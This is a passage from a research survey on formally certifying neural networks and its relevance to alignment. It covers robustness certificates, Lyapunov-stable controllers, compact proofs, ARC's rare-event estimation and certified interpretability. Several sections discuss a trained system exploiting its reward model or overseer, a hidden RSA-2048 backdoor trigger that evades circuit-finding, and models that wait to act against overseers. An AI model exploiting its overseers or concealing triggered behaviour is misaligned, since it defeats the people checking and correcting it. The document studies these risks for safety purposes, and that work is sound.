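
The strongest evidence for the view that certification is a dead end is how little of the problem researchers have solved. After eight years, nobody can certify even half of a set of tiny photographs against pixel changes of 8/255, although this was supposed to be the simple case, with a ready-made specification. Progress on accuracy under attack has also slowed. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes a plateau well short of full robustness on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

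A separate criticism is that the problem was never very realistic. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that real attackers have many other options, such as rotating an image, sticking a patch on an object or searching for an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can usually submit any picture, and has no reason to stay within 8/255 of a particular one.

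Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, whether or not the current answer is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label with 75 per cent of the votes would therefore receive a certificate for every image. An adversarial image can also have a certificate. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to narrow the search for adversarial images.

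How serious this is depends on how much the attacker can change an image. If the attacker can change it by at most ε, and the altered image has a certificate with a radius of at least ε, then the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same label, so the attack has failed. Kolter and Wong proposed flagging any image without such a certificate, which would catch every successful attack of the permitted size but also flag some harmless images. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for an attacker limited in this way. Their criticism is strongest where the limit is unrealistic, which brings it back to Gilmer's point.

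A supporter of the stepping-stone view can concede all of this about security. Certified training needs a set of inputs, a way to bound the outputs and a loss, and none of these has to involve pixels. For DeepMind's pendulum network, for example, the loss could penalise the highest energy that the bounds allow. De Palma's comparison of teacher and student is strong evidence that training can make a network provable when a verifier could not otherwise handle it. Certified training is probably the part of robustness research most likely to transfer to alignment. The drop in ordinary accuracy may be larger there, though, since it was larger at 8/255 than at 2/255 and the input sets in an alignment guarantee would be much larger than either.

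### Overseers that can be exploited

FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, has reason to care about robustness even if nobody tampers with photographs, because many alignment proposals use helper models to train or check the main system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main system learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training pushes the main system towards them. The main system therefore acts as an attacker on the reward model, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

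FAR AI's researchers rate this risk as high for reward models and for most methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. They consider it lower for tools that only audit a finished model, because the model doesn't train on their output. They also don't expect the problem to go away just because models become more capable. They trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo with less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

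Current certificates would help such an overseer only a little. They could guarantee that a reward model which rejects a particular harmful answer also rejects small variations of it. But the main system can produce an answer quite different from any that people have examined. The reward model may wrongly approve that answer, and the approval may be just as certifiable as a correct one. Cullen's objection is therefore more serious here than for images, because training pushes the main system toward answers that the overseer misjudges.

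FAR AI would count robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, and would tolerate smaller errors. Fairly loose bounds could meet this lower standard. For example, if a reward model has a known Lipschitz constant, its score can rise by only a limited amount per unit of distance from an answer that people have rated. This limit is useful only if distance is measured so that nearby answers deserve similar scores. Counting changed words would not work, because "transfer the money" and "do not transfer the money" differ by only two. FAR AI's researchers are more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the helper models are exploitable, partly because so much research on robustness has brought only modest progress.

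## Neural controllers proved stable together with the system they steer

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a machine, such as a drone's height, tilt and speed, and chooses the next action. Engineers usually want it to be stable, meaning it brings the machine to a target state and keeps it there. Stability depends on how the machine behaves over time, not on a single pass through a neural network. Since 2024, researchers have nevertheless proved stability for small neural controllers with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has been winning the competitions.

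### Lyapunov functions

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system is stable without following it through time. The method uses a function V that assigns a number to every state, as energy does. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If each step reduces V by at least a fixed positive fraction κ, V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target.

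The Lyapunov condition involves only one step, but if it holds for every state in a region that the system cannot leave, it holds at every later step too. A Lyapunov proof therefore needs only one copy of the controller, however long the machine runs, while DeepMind's proof about output length needed a separate copy of the model for each step.

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, with zero as the target. Left alone, it multiplies x by 1.5 at each step and so drifts away. A controller with two ReLUs corrects this:

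u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
x' = 1.5x + u

Here u equals −x for every x, so the next state x' is 0.5x. With V = x², the next value of V is 0.25x², a fall of three quarters.

Plain interval arithmetic fails to prove this for x in [0.5, 1]. It puts 1.5x in [0.75, 1.5] and u in [−1, −0.5], so x' lies in [−0.25, 1]. V could then be as low as 0.25 before the step and as high as 1 after it, so these bounds don't rule out an increase. They are this loose because interval arithmetic treats 1.5x and u as independent, although both depend on the same x.

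Branch and bound fixes the problem. On a piece [a, b] with a above zero, the upper limit on x' is 1.5b − a. V provably falls if that limit is below a, so the piece must be narrower than a/3. The pieces [0.5, 0.66], [0.66, 0.87] and [0.87, 1] all pass. On the first, for example, x' is at most 0.49, which is below 0.5.

The pieces have to shrink as they approach zero. Getting ten times closer takes about eight more pieces, and no finite number of them reaches zero, where V does not fall. Bounds written as expressions in x allow much larger pieces, because they give x' = 0.5x exactly for positive x. With well-chosen straight lines around the squares, the upper end of a single piece can be almost 14 times its lower end, but these bounds also fail at zero.

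A small region around the target therefore needs separate treatment. Suppose the pieces cover everything between 0.001 and 1 on both sides of zero, leaving a gap around zero itself. If the state is in the gap, intervals show that the next state is at most 0.0025 from zero, and if that next state is outside the gap, V falls again. The state must therefore end up within 0.0025 of the target and stay there. This is slightly weaker than convergence to zero, but good enough for most machines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method in its introductory example, letting V rise by up to a tiny tolerance.

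### Pendulums, vehicles and drones

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained controllers together with their Lyapunov functions and then verified the pairs. One controller balances a pendulum upright, another keeps a vehicle on a path, and a third hovers a drone that moves only in a vertical plane.

In two harder versions, the controller does not see the full state. For the pendulum, it gets the angle but not the speed, and for the drone, it gets only a few distances from a laser sensor. A second network, the observer, estimates the rest. The proof must treat the observer's errors as additional state variables, which raises the number of variables for the laser-guided drone from four to eight. Yang and colleagues believe these were the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers that work from partial observations.

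The verifier checks a box of states, but no controller can recover from every corner of a large box. Earlier methods demanded that V fall everywhere in the box, and then certified only the largest set of the form "V below some threshold" that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues asked for less. For every state x in the box, they required that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' is still in the box.

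The verified region is the set of states in the box where V is below ρ. In the paper's own example, each step multiplies two state variables by 0.9, and V is the squared distance from the target. On a square around the target, the older condition certifies only the inscribed circle, which is 79 per cent of the area, while the new condition certifies the whole square. For the drone, the older condition did not work at all, because attacks kept finding violations during training.

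Yang and colleagues searched for states that violated the condition and trained the networks on them. This removes violations but does not tighten a verifier's bounds, a problem De Palma's teacher network also had. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trained on the bounds instead. Bounds over the entire box would have been too loose to be useful, so they cut the box into pieces and, during training, split every piece that still failed. For the laser-guided drone, the number of pieces grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. By the end of training, 94 per cent of them passed, and α,β-CROWN split the rest further until all passed.

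The table gives Shi and colleagues' estimates of the volume of each verified region. Volumes are comparable only within a row, because each system has its own variables and units.

| System | State variables | Region, Yang | Verification time, Yang | Region, Shi | Verification time, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, high torque limit | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle on a path, high steering limit | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 3.0 s |
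| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 6.26 | 94 s | 12.2 | 5.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | not given | not given | 1.35 | 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | not given | not given | 47.0 | 16 s |
| Drone, full state | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s |
| Drone, laser sensor | 8 | 0.0000000067 | 8.9 h | 0.0000011 | 0.8 h |

In the last row, the region's volume grew 164-fold, equivalent to making it about 1.9 times as wide in each of its eight dimensions. The larger region still fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box, which covers heights within 10 centimetres of the target and tilts of up to 36 degrees.

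Shi and colleagues' verifier started from the pieces that training had already produced, and without them it had not finished verifying the laser-guided drone after 12 hours. Training took two hours, compared with under eight minutes for Yang's method, so training and verification together took 2.8 hours, against 9.0 for Yang's. For the drone with full state, the longer training made Shi's method slightly slower overall than Yang's older one.

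A network can also satisfy the condition trivially by making the verified region tiny, so Shi and colleagues added a loss term that penalises small regions. DeepMind's specifications had similar loopholes, but this one is easy to detect because anyone can check the size of the region.

### What came from robustness research

Most of the methods came from work on certifying neural network robustness. α,β-CROWN's linear bound propagation treats the controller, the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function V as one calculation and bounds the result. Yang and colleagues had to add support for operations in their equations, such as sines and cosines. To find violations, they used projected gradient descent, the standard attack for finding adversarial images. For training, Shi and colleagues reused a method from image classifiers that computes interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear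 bounds for the final result.

Branch and bound needed more adaptation. For controllers, α,β-CROWN splits the box of states instead of the ReLUs, and Yang and colleagues changed the rule for choosing cuts so that more of them fall at the target, where the margin is smallest. Splitting the box during training was new, because the small balls around images don't need to be split.

According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, the verifier can now attempt any statement of the form "F(x) > 0 for every x in a box", provided that F consists of supported operations. Switching from stability to another property, such as safety (never entering a forbidden set of states), usually means changing a few lines of code. Brix and colleagues report that the developers of α,β-CROWN also submitted Yang's drone controllers to the 2024 competition as a benchmark for general-purpose tools.

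This is strong evidence for the stepping-stone view as it applies to algorithms and training. Some of the people who built the tools also applied them to controllers. The resulting guarantee covers behaviour over unlimited time, across a region much larger than a ball around one data point.

### Attempts at larger systems

Going from six variables to eight took a lot of computation, and later researchers have found it hard to go further. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in continuous time, where V must fall at every instant. The condition then involves the slope of V multiplied by the speed of the system, a product that straight lines bound poorly. With two variables, α,β-CROWN finished in about four seconds, at least 30 times faster than dReal, the solver that earlier researchers had mostly used, but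 it took 21 hours for the pole on a cart, which has four variables.

For the six-variable drone, they proved only that it never leaves a certain region. The proof took 58 hours and requires V to fall only in a thin band at the region's edge, so it does not show that the drone ever reaches the target. They also trained a controller for a drone that moves in three dimensions and has 12 state variables. Even though all of more than a million simulated flights reached the target, attacks could often still find states where V failed to fall.

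A program can instead avoid loose bounds by going one by one through the cells of states on which a ReLU network is linear and checking V exactly on each. *Hyperlyve* (2026) does this for shallow networks and reports better results than existing verifiers on several benchmarks. A second *Hyperlyve* paper (2026) extends the method to deep networks, on the grounds that branch and bound often takes too much computation for complex systems with more variables.

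Verification takes so much computation mainly because of the number of variables, since the networks are tiny. Yang's drone controllers have two layers of eight neurons, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network. To verify the laser-guided drone, Shi and colleagues' verifier went through 2.7 billion pieces at nearly a million a second. If a system with 16 variables needed equally fine cuts along each one, the number of pieces would be squared, and the same computer would need about 250,000 years. This is a crude estimate, because a good verifier cuts finely only where it must, but better hardware alone won't make verification practical at that scale.

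### The dead-end reply

Someone who thinks certification is a dead end for alignment can accept all of these proofs. They were possible because the engineers had equations for how the machine moves, a few state variables, and a goal they could write as a single point. Engineers have none of these for an agent working on a company's computers.

Researchers have made the most progress in relaxing the need for exact equations. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for disturbances whose size can depend on the state, and tests the method on six simulated systems. In the scalar example, if an unknown push of at most 0.3 times |x| is added to each step, the next state is still at most 0.8 times as far from zero as the current one, so V still falls. The same proof covers every machine whose true multiplier lies between 1.2 and 1.8.

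A learned model can also replace the equations, as in a 2026 competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, which uses a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's equations. A proof about that network applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the drone. That is feasible for a drone with known equations, but nobody has equations for the users and web pages that an agent deals with.

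The observers in Yang's work partly relax a related assumption, that the controller knows the state. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate of the state but not for a noisy sensor. There has been much less progress on handling more variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* still describes very large systems as a fundamental challenge. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on a network's internal values during training as well as on its inputs, which might help if only a few values matter.

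None of this work relaxes the third condition. Even when engineers can write a goal down, they may make a mistake in coding it. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in an earlier team's work on the vertical take-off aircraft. That team meant to exempt from checking only a small box around the target, where all six variables are close to zero, but its program exempted every state in which any one of them was close to zero. This left out almost half of the states it was supposed to check. After the team corrected the error, training no longer succeeded.

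Still, the engineers did not have to write V, because training found it. Nobody has to trust V either, because the verifier checks the conditions on it over the whole region and rejects it if they fail. By contrast, somebody has to trust Christiano's learned overseer. With this check, machines can take over the search for a certificate, which was long the difficult part of Lyapunov's method. The same approach might work for a rule that an agent must never leave a set of permitted states, but somebody would still have to define that set.

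## Proofs about small transformers and the turn to heuristic explanations

General-purpose verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work the same way whatever a network computes. Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's weights to find the algorithm they carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether knowing this algorithm lets people prove more about the network with less computation.

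### Finding the largest of four numbers

The team trained small transformers to identify the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head, which assigns a weight to every number in the list and outputs a weighted average of information from them. The team trained 151 of these models from different random starting parameters, and another 604 to test other list lengths. On average, the 151 models gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ possible lists (about 16.8 million).

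The property to prove was a lower bound on this accuracy. Unlike local robustness, this property covers every possible input and tolerates some mistakes. The specification was still ready-made, since a simple program can find the largest of four numbers.

All the models worked in much the same way. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so a 50 gets about 40 times the weight of a 47. The model then copies the number with the most weight. Another path passes the last number in the list straight to the output, but it makes almost no difference.

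Gross and colleagues turned this description into 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (run every list) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
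| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one of the tricks | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes an average. If the model is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the lists are. The program computes only once the parts that many cases share.

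The sub-cubic proof uses more of the description. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program groups them and assumes the worst member of the group each time, instead of examining them one by one. This takes a sixteenth of the computation, but the accuracy it proves is 25 percentage points lower.

The trick in the last row tightens a kind of loose bound that also occurs with plain intervals. Suppose a program has to find the minimum of (−y) + (y + z), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1. The sum is just z, so its minimum is 0. But minimising the two brackets separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because the two minima use different values of y. The trick moves the second bracket's average over z, which is y + 0.05, into the first. The first bracket then equals 0.05, the second is at least −0.05, and the bound is exact. The trick doubled the proved accuracy,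 but using it requires knowing which terms hardly vary, and that knowledge comes from the interpretation of the model.

If the interpretation is wrong, the proof gives a loose bound but never a false one. Nobody has to trust the people who interpreted the model, just as nobody has to trust the training that finds a Lyapunov function. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means. The results support this use, since the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

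### Why small errors add up

The shortest proofs were disappointing because of the parts of the model that the description leaves out. How strongly the last number in a list attends to each of the others depends on a 64-by-64 table. The strongest pattern in this table, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the table with that pattern alone causes only a small error.

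But the table is itself a product of several matrices, and multiplying them takes much of the computation that a short proof should avoid. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification again causes a small error, but the total error now depends on how these errors combine. They hardly build up in the real models, but the only way the team knew to confirm this was to multiply the matrices after all. Without that step, the proof has to use the worst-case total, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy becomes trivial.

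A proven bound on an error can be much larger than the actual error. Suppose 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, add up. If they are independent, the total is typically about 1 in size, but if they all have the same sign, it is 100. A proof that cannot exclude the second case must use 100, even if the true total is close to 1. If this hundredfold overestimate compounds over three successive layers, the bound may be a million times too large.

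The team suspected that there is often no short reason why such errors do not build up. The errors may be unrelated, in which case studying the model further would not shorten the proof.

### ARC's case against provable guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had funded the work and drew a more drastic conclusion from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released with the paper in June 2024, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" but describes the compact proofs as a useful "springboard towards alternatives". ARC liked the finding that shorter proofs go with better explanations. It objected to the notion of proof, which it considers too strict because a proof must cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

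Proving that errors are unrelated means proving an absence of structure, which mathematicians also find very hard. Such a proof has to exclude every possible pattern, including those nobody has thought of, whereas proving that a pattern exists only requires exhibiting it. The digits of π look random, and a tenth of them appear to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. ARC gives the outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions and the spread of a gas through a room as further examples.

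ARC proposes assuming that structure is absent instead of proving it. A heuristic explanation is a best guess that accounts for any structure someone has pointed out and treats everything else as random. For example, the best guess for the fraction of π's decimal digits that are zero is one tenth. Anyone who finds a pattern in the digits can revise the guess to account for it, whereas a correct proof never needs revising.

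Interpretability researchers already reason like this. In one image network, a neuron that detects curves gets its signal from another curve detector in an earlier layer. A proof that the signal arrives would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels it. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, applied the same reasoning to the models that find the largest number. He estimated the error terms that the cubic proof bounds, and the resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved limits were.

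### A circuit that always answers TRUE

A best guess can be poor, so ARC needed a way to measure how much an explanation explains. It uses surprise, measured in bits. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The total surprise is that of the explanation itself (roughly, the number of yes-or-no facts it takes from the network) plus whatever surprise remains after accepting it.

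ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which allow 256 combinations. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each pass all eight inputs through their own seven gates, and an OR gate joins the two results. The circuit looks random, but it always outputs TRUE.

| What somebody has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Remaining surprise | Total |
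|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE answers is treated as a coin toss and has a surprise of one bit, for a total of 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the surprise of each answer to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256.

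The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Where one half has a NOT gate directly on an input, the other half has none, and in all later layers the two halves match. Corresponding values in the two halves therefore start as opposites. They stay opposite if the next pair of gates is an AND and an OR, but the correlation averages out to zero if both gates are the same kind. With gates chosen at random, the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 at the inputs to −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE only slightly, and the 15 bits needed to specify the pattern offset almost all of the gain.

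The last step is to notice that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. One half therefore always outputs true, which leaves nothing surprising to explain. ARC's author built the circuit by negating a random top half, so there should be no shorter explanation.

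The final explanation is also a proof, but the one before it is not. That earlier explanation estimated a 78 per cent chance of TRUE when the actual chance was 100 per cent, because the estimate could reflect only the structure that somebody had noticed. For a hash function, ARC expects nobody could do better than treating the output as random.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the more practical test of whether its estimates beat random sampling, which runs a model on random inputs and averages the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* ties this test to ARC's plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. A detector, itself an AI system, would recognise catastrophic outputs, but if these are rare, sampling will not find any.

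ARC's example is a detector that responds only when three conditions hold at once. If each holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, all three hold once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Measuring that rate directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but three million are enough to measure the conditions separately. The result would be a certificate with a statistical meaning, of the kind Christiano hoped for in 2018.

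ARC conjectures that this is possible in general and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. According to the conjecture, every kind of network has a method that can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling in the same computing time. The method is given an explanation of the particular network's structure, and it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The explanation can be no larger than the network itself, and people need not understand it. ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions so that it can't just state the answer to one.

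ARC's first results concerned mathematical problems, such as how much of a sphere lies on the right side of several random planes. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported results for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The MLPs in the paper have random weights, as a network does before training starts.

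The two-neuron network from the first section shows the idea. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables. Then x1 + x2 is normal with variance 2. The average of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean zero and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), which here is 0.564. The same holds for x1 − x2, so the average of y is 0.564 + 0.564 − 1 = 0.128. This calculation uses only the weights. Sampling would need about 14,000 inputs to get within roughly 0.01 of the answer.

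In deeper layers the values are no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first are averages and covariances, and later ones measure how far the distribution departs from normal. The method passes these numbers from layer to layer, much as bound propagation passes limits. Because it describes which values are likely rather than which are possible, unrelated errors can cancel.

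For networks of width n and fixed depth, they proved that the method needs on the order of n/ε² operations for an average error of ε, while sampling needs on the order of n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation.

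The results for rare events bear more directly on safety. Drawing N samples reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as sampling, the new method sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than one in N. The team also used the method's estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

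ARC acknowledges that the method gets worse with depth and often takes more time than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has optimised the code. The main limit is that it relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and someone or something would have to identify them. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, following a network through training, to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. It has since launched a public contest, ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd, but the contest also concerns random networks.

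Earlier work had applied such methods to more complex models. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling on those models too, and the team then turned to simpler models to develop the theory.

### What an estimate can miss

None of this guarantees anything about a particular network. Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the average error over randomly drawn networks, so the error for any single network may be larger. Trained networks also don't resemble random draws, because training selects their weights for their effects.

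A missed connection can also make a dangerous model look safe, an error that a sound verifier never makes. If the three conditions in ARC's example always occur together, the true rate of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC replies that such a coincidence must have a reason, and that the explanation can include that reason once someone finds it. An ARC researcher, giving his own views in 2026, grants that an estimate based on a false assumption of independence can be terrible. He adds that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

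Structure may also be hidden. According to the same researcher, most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. If finding the explanation takes as long as finding the weights, this would roughly double the computation for training. ARC considers that increase small.

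ARC's estimator also does not check the explanation it receives, so anyone who relies on its estimate must trust the program that wrote the explanation, much as Christiano's plan required trust in a learned overseer. ARC defends this by arguing that, if its conjecture is true, the estimates are already accurate on average over training runs, and that some relevant facts have no short proof. For example, if training tried many sets of weights and kept one that behaves unusually badly by chance, the explanation can only include this as an unproven claim. This defense is reasonable, but the approach lacks an advantage of the compact proofs, in which a wrong interpretation cannot produce a false bound.

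The approach also still needs a specification, because it relies on a definition of catastrophe. The ARC researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

ARC's case against worst-case proofs seems strong for large networks, though the direct evidence comes from one toy task. The method ARC proposes instead has a narrower record than existing verifiers, which at least work on trained networks. The history still fits the stepping-stone view, though in an unexpected way. An attempt at proof identified the obstacle precisely, and ARC responded with a method that keeps the layer-by-layer structure of bound propagation but drops the proof.

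### Verifiers turned on the inside of a network

Some verification researchers have moved toward interpretability and started to prove claims about a network's internal parts. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers usually fix everything outside it at constant values, a step called patching, and check on some examples whether the output stays close to the full network's.

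A circuit that passes on those examples may fail on inputs very close to them. For example, one circuit in the two-neuron network keeps only h1 and fixes h2 at 1, its value at the input (1, 0). At that input, the circuit and the full network both output 1. But when the input can move by up to 0.4 in each coordinate, the circuit computes x1 + x2 while the network computes 2x1 − 1, and the two can differ by as much as 0.8.

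Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to rule out such failures. (Katz was the lead author of *Reluplex*.) They join the network and the circuit into one network with shared inputs, and the verifier proves that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for all inputs in a neighbourhood. A search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. The components are neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the other tasks. The table compares these circuits with ones found by the same search when it checks removals on sampled inputs instead of by proof.

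| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the neighbourhood | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet runway images | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits hold by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the ones found by sampling. The sampled search took under a second, but most of the explanations it found were wrong somewhere very close to the examples that supported them.

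Hadad and colleagues also proved a second kind of claim, in which the components outside the circuit may take any values they could take for inputs in the neighbourhood. For circuits found by the usual method of setting those components to zero, this claim held in 38 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the data set.

Even a certified circuit can contain unnecessary components. Suppose its output is the exclusive or of three components with values x2, x1 and x1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing one copy changes the output, but removing both does not, so a search that tests one removal at a time would keep both. The paper shows that this cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, and gives conditions under which that holds.

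These are small vision models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) applied a similar idea to language models, using transformers that ranged from 1,218 parameters to the 355 million of GPT-2 medium. A typical claim is that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same word under any small change to the numbers that represent the sentence.

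Their method uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose bound propagation puts three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier could not determine which word gets the most attention. But the three lower limits sum to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Zhang and colleagues certified 70.2 per cent of cases. A search for counterexamples showed that no method could certify more than 72.7 per cent. In the second layer, the figures were 47.9 and 78.1 per cent. For the second layer of GPT-2 medium, with half the perturbation, they were 41.1 and 90.9 per cent, and each example took about 45 minutes. The parameter counts somewhat overstate the achievement, because a claim about the second layer does not involve the many layers above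 it. Bounding a whole transformer's output is a separate and harder problem.

The paper also uses the word "certified" for two different kinds of result. The first-layer results are proofs. For deeper layers, the method approximates the layers below and has to allow for the error. The researchers estimated this error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, but that doesn't prove the resulting limit always holds. The gap between a sampled limit and a proven one may be large. On a small four-layer transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 per cent of the limit they could prove.

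One of the first-layer proofs corrects an impression from earlier interpretability research, which had identified two heads in GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice. With a perturbation of 0.0005, they could certify head 0.10 on all 60 sentences but head 0.1 on only one. With a perturbation of 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence.

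A head with a high certified rate is not necessarily useful. In a model with 1,218 parameters and two heads, the head with the more stable attention contributed almost nothing. The task was to find a repeated item, which requires attention that shifts with the input. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5 per cent when heads were removed using the certified results, compared with 78.5 per cent when they were removed using the usual gradient-based method.

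### Does this answer the charge about inputs and outputs?

Researchers have begun to state properties of a network's internal values and prove them, so it is no longer correct to say that verifiers can deal only with inputs and outputs. Bound propagation has always computed limits for every internal value. Earlier work by Gross and colleagues used a model's internals only to prove something about its outputs.

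The charge still applies to the properties proved so far. Where an attention head attends is an internal fact, but nobody knows which internal facts distinguish a model that follows its overseers' intentions from one that is waiting for an opportunity to act against them. If interpretability researchers found such a fact and defined it precisely, a verifier could check it.

A second weakness is that the neighbourhoods are very small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certified set of that size contains no sentence except the original. They also tried a much larger set, spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The certified rate for the main focus of attention was between 43 and 57 per cent for one head and between 0 and 57 per cent for the other.

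The small size of the certified neighbourhoods matters most when misbehaviour is hidden. For example, the model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 has components that recognise those factors. These components stay inactive on ordinary inputs, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit would remove them. The verifier would then correctly certify that the remaining circuit matches the model near those inputs. To keep the dangerous components in the circuit, the researchers would need a set of inputs that activates them, and finding one is the problem that relaxed adversarial training was meant to solve.

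## Certificates for language models

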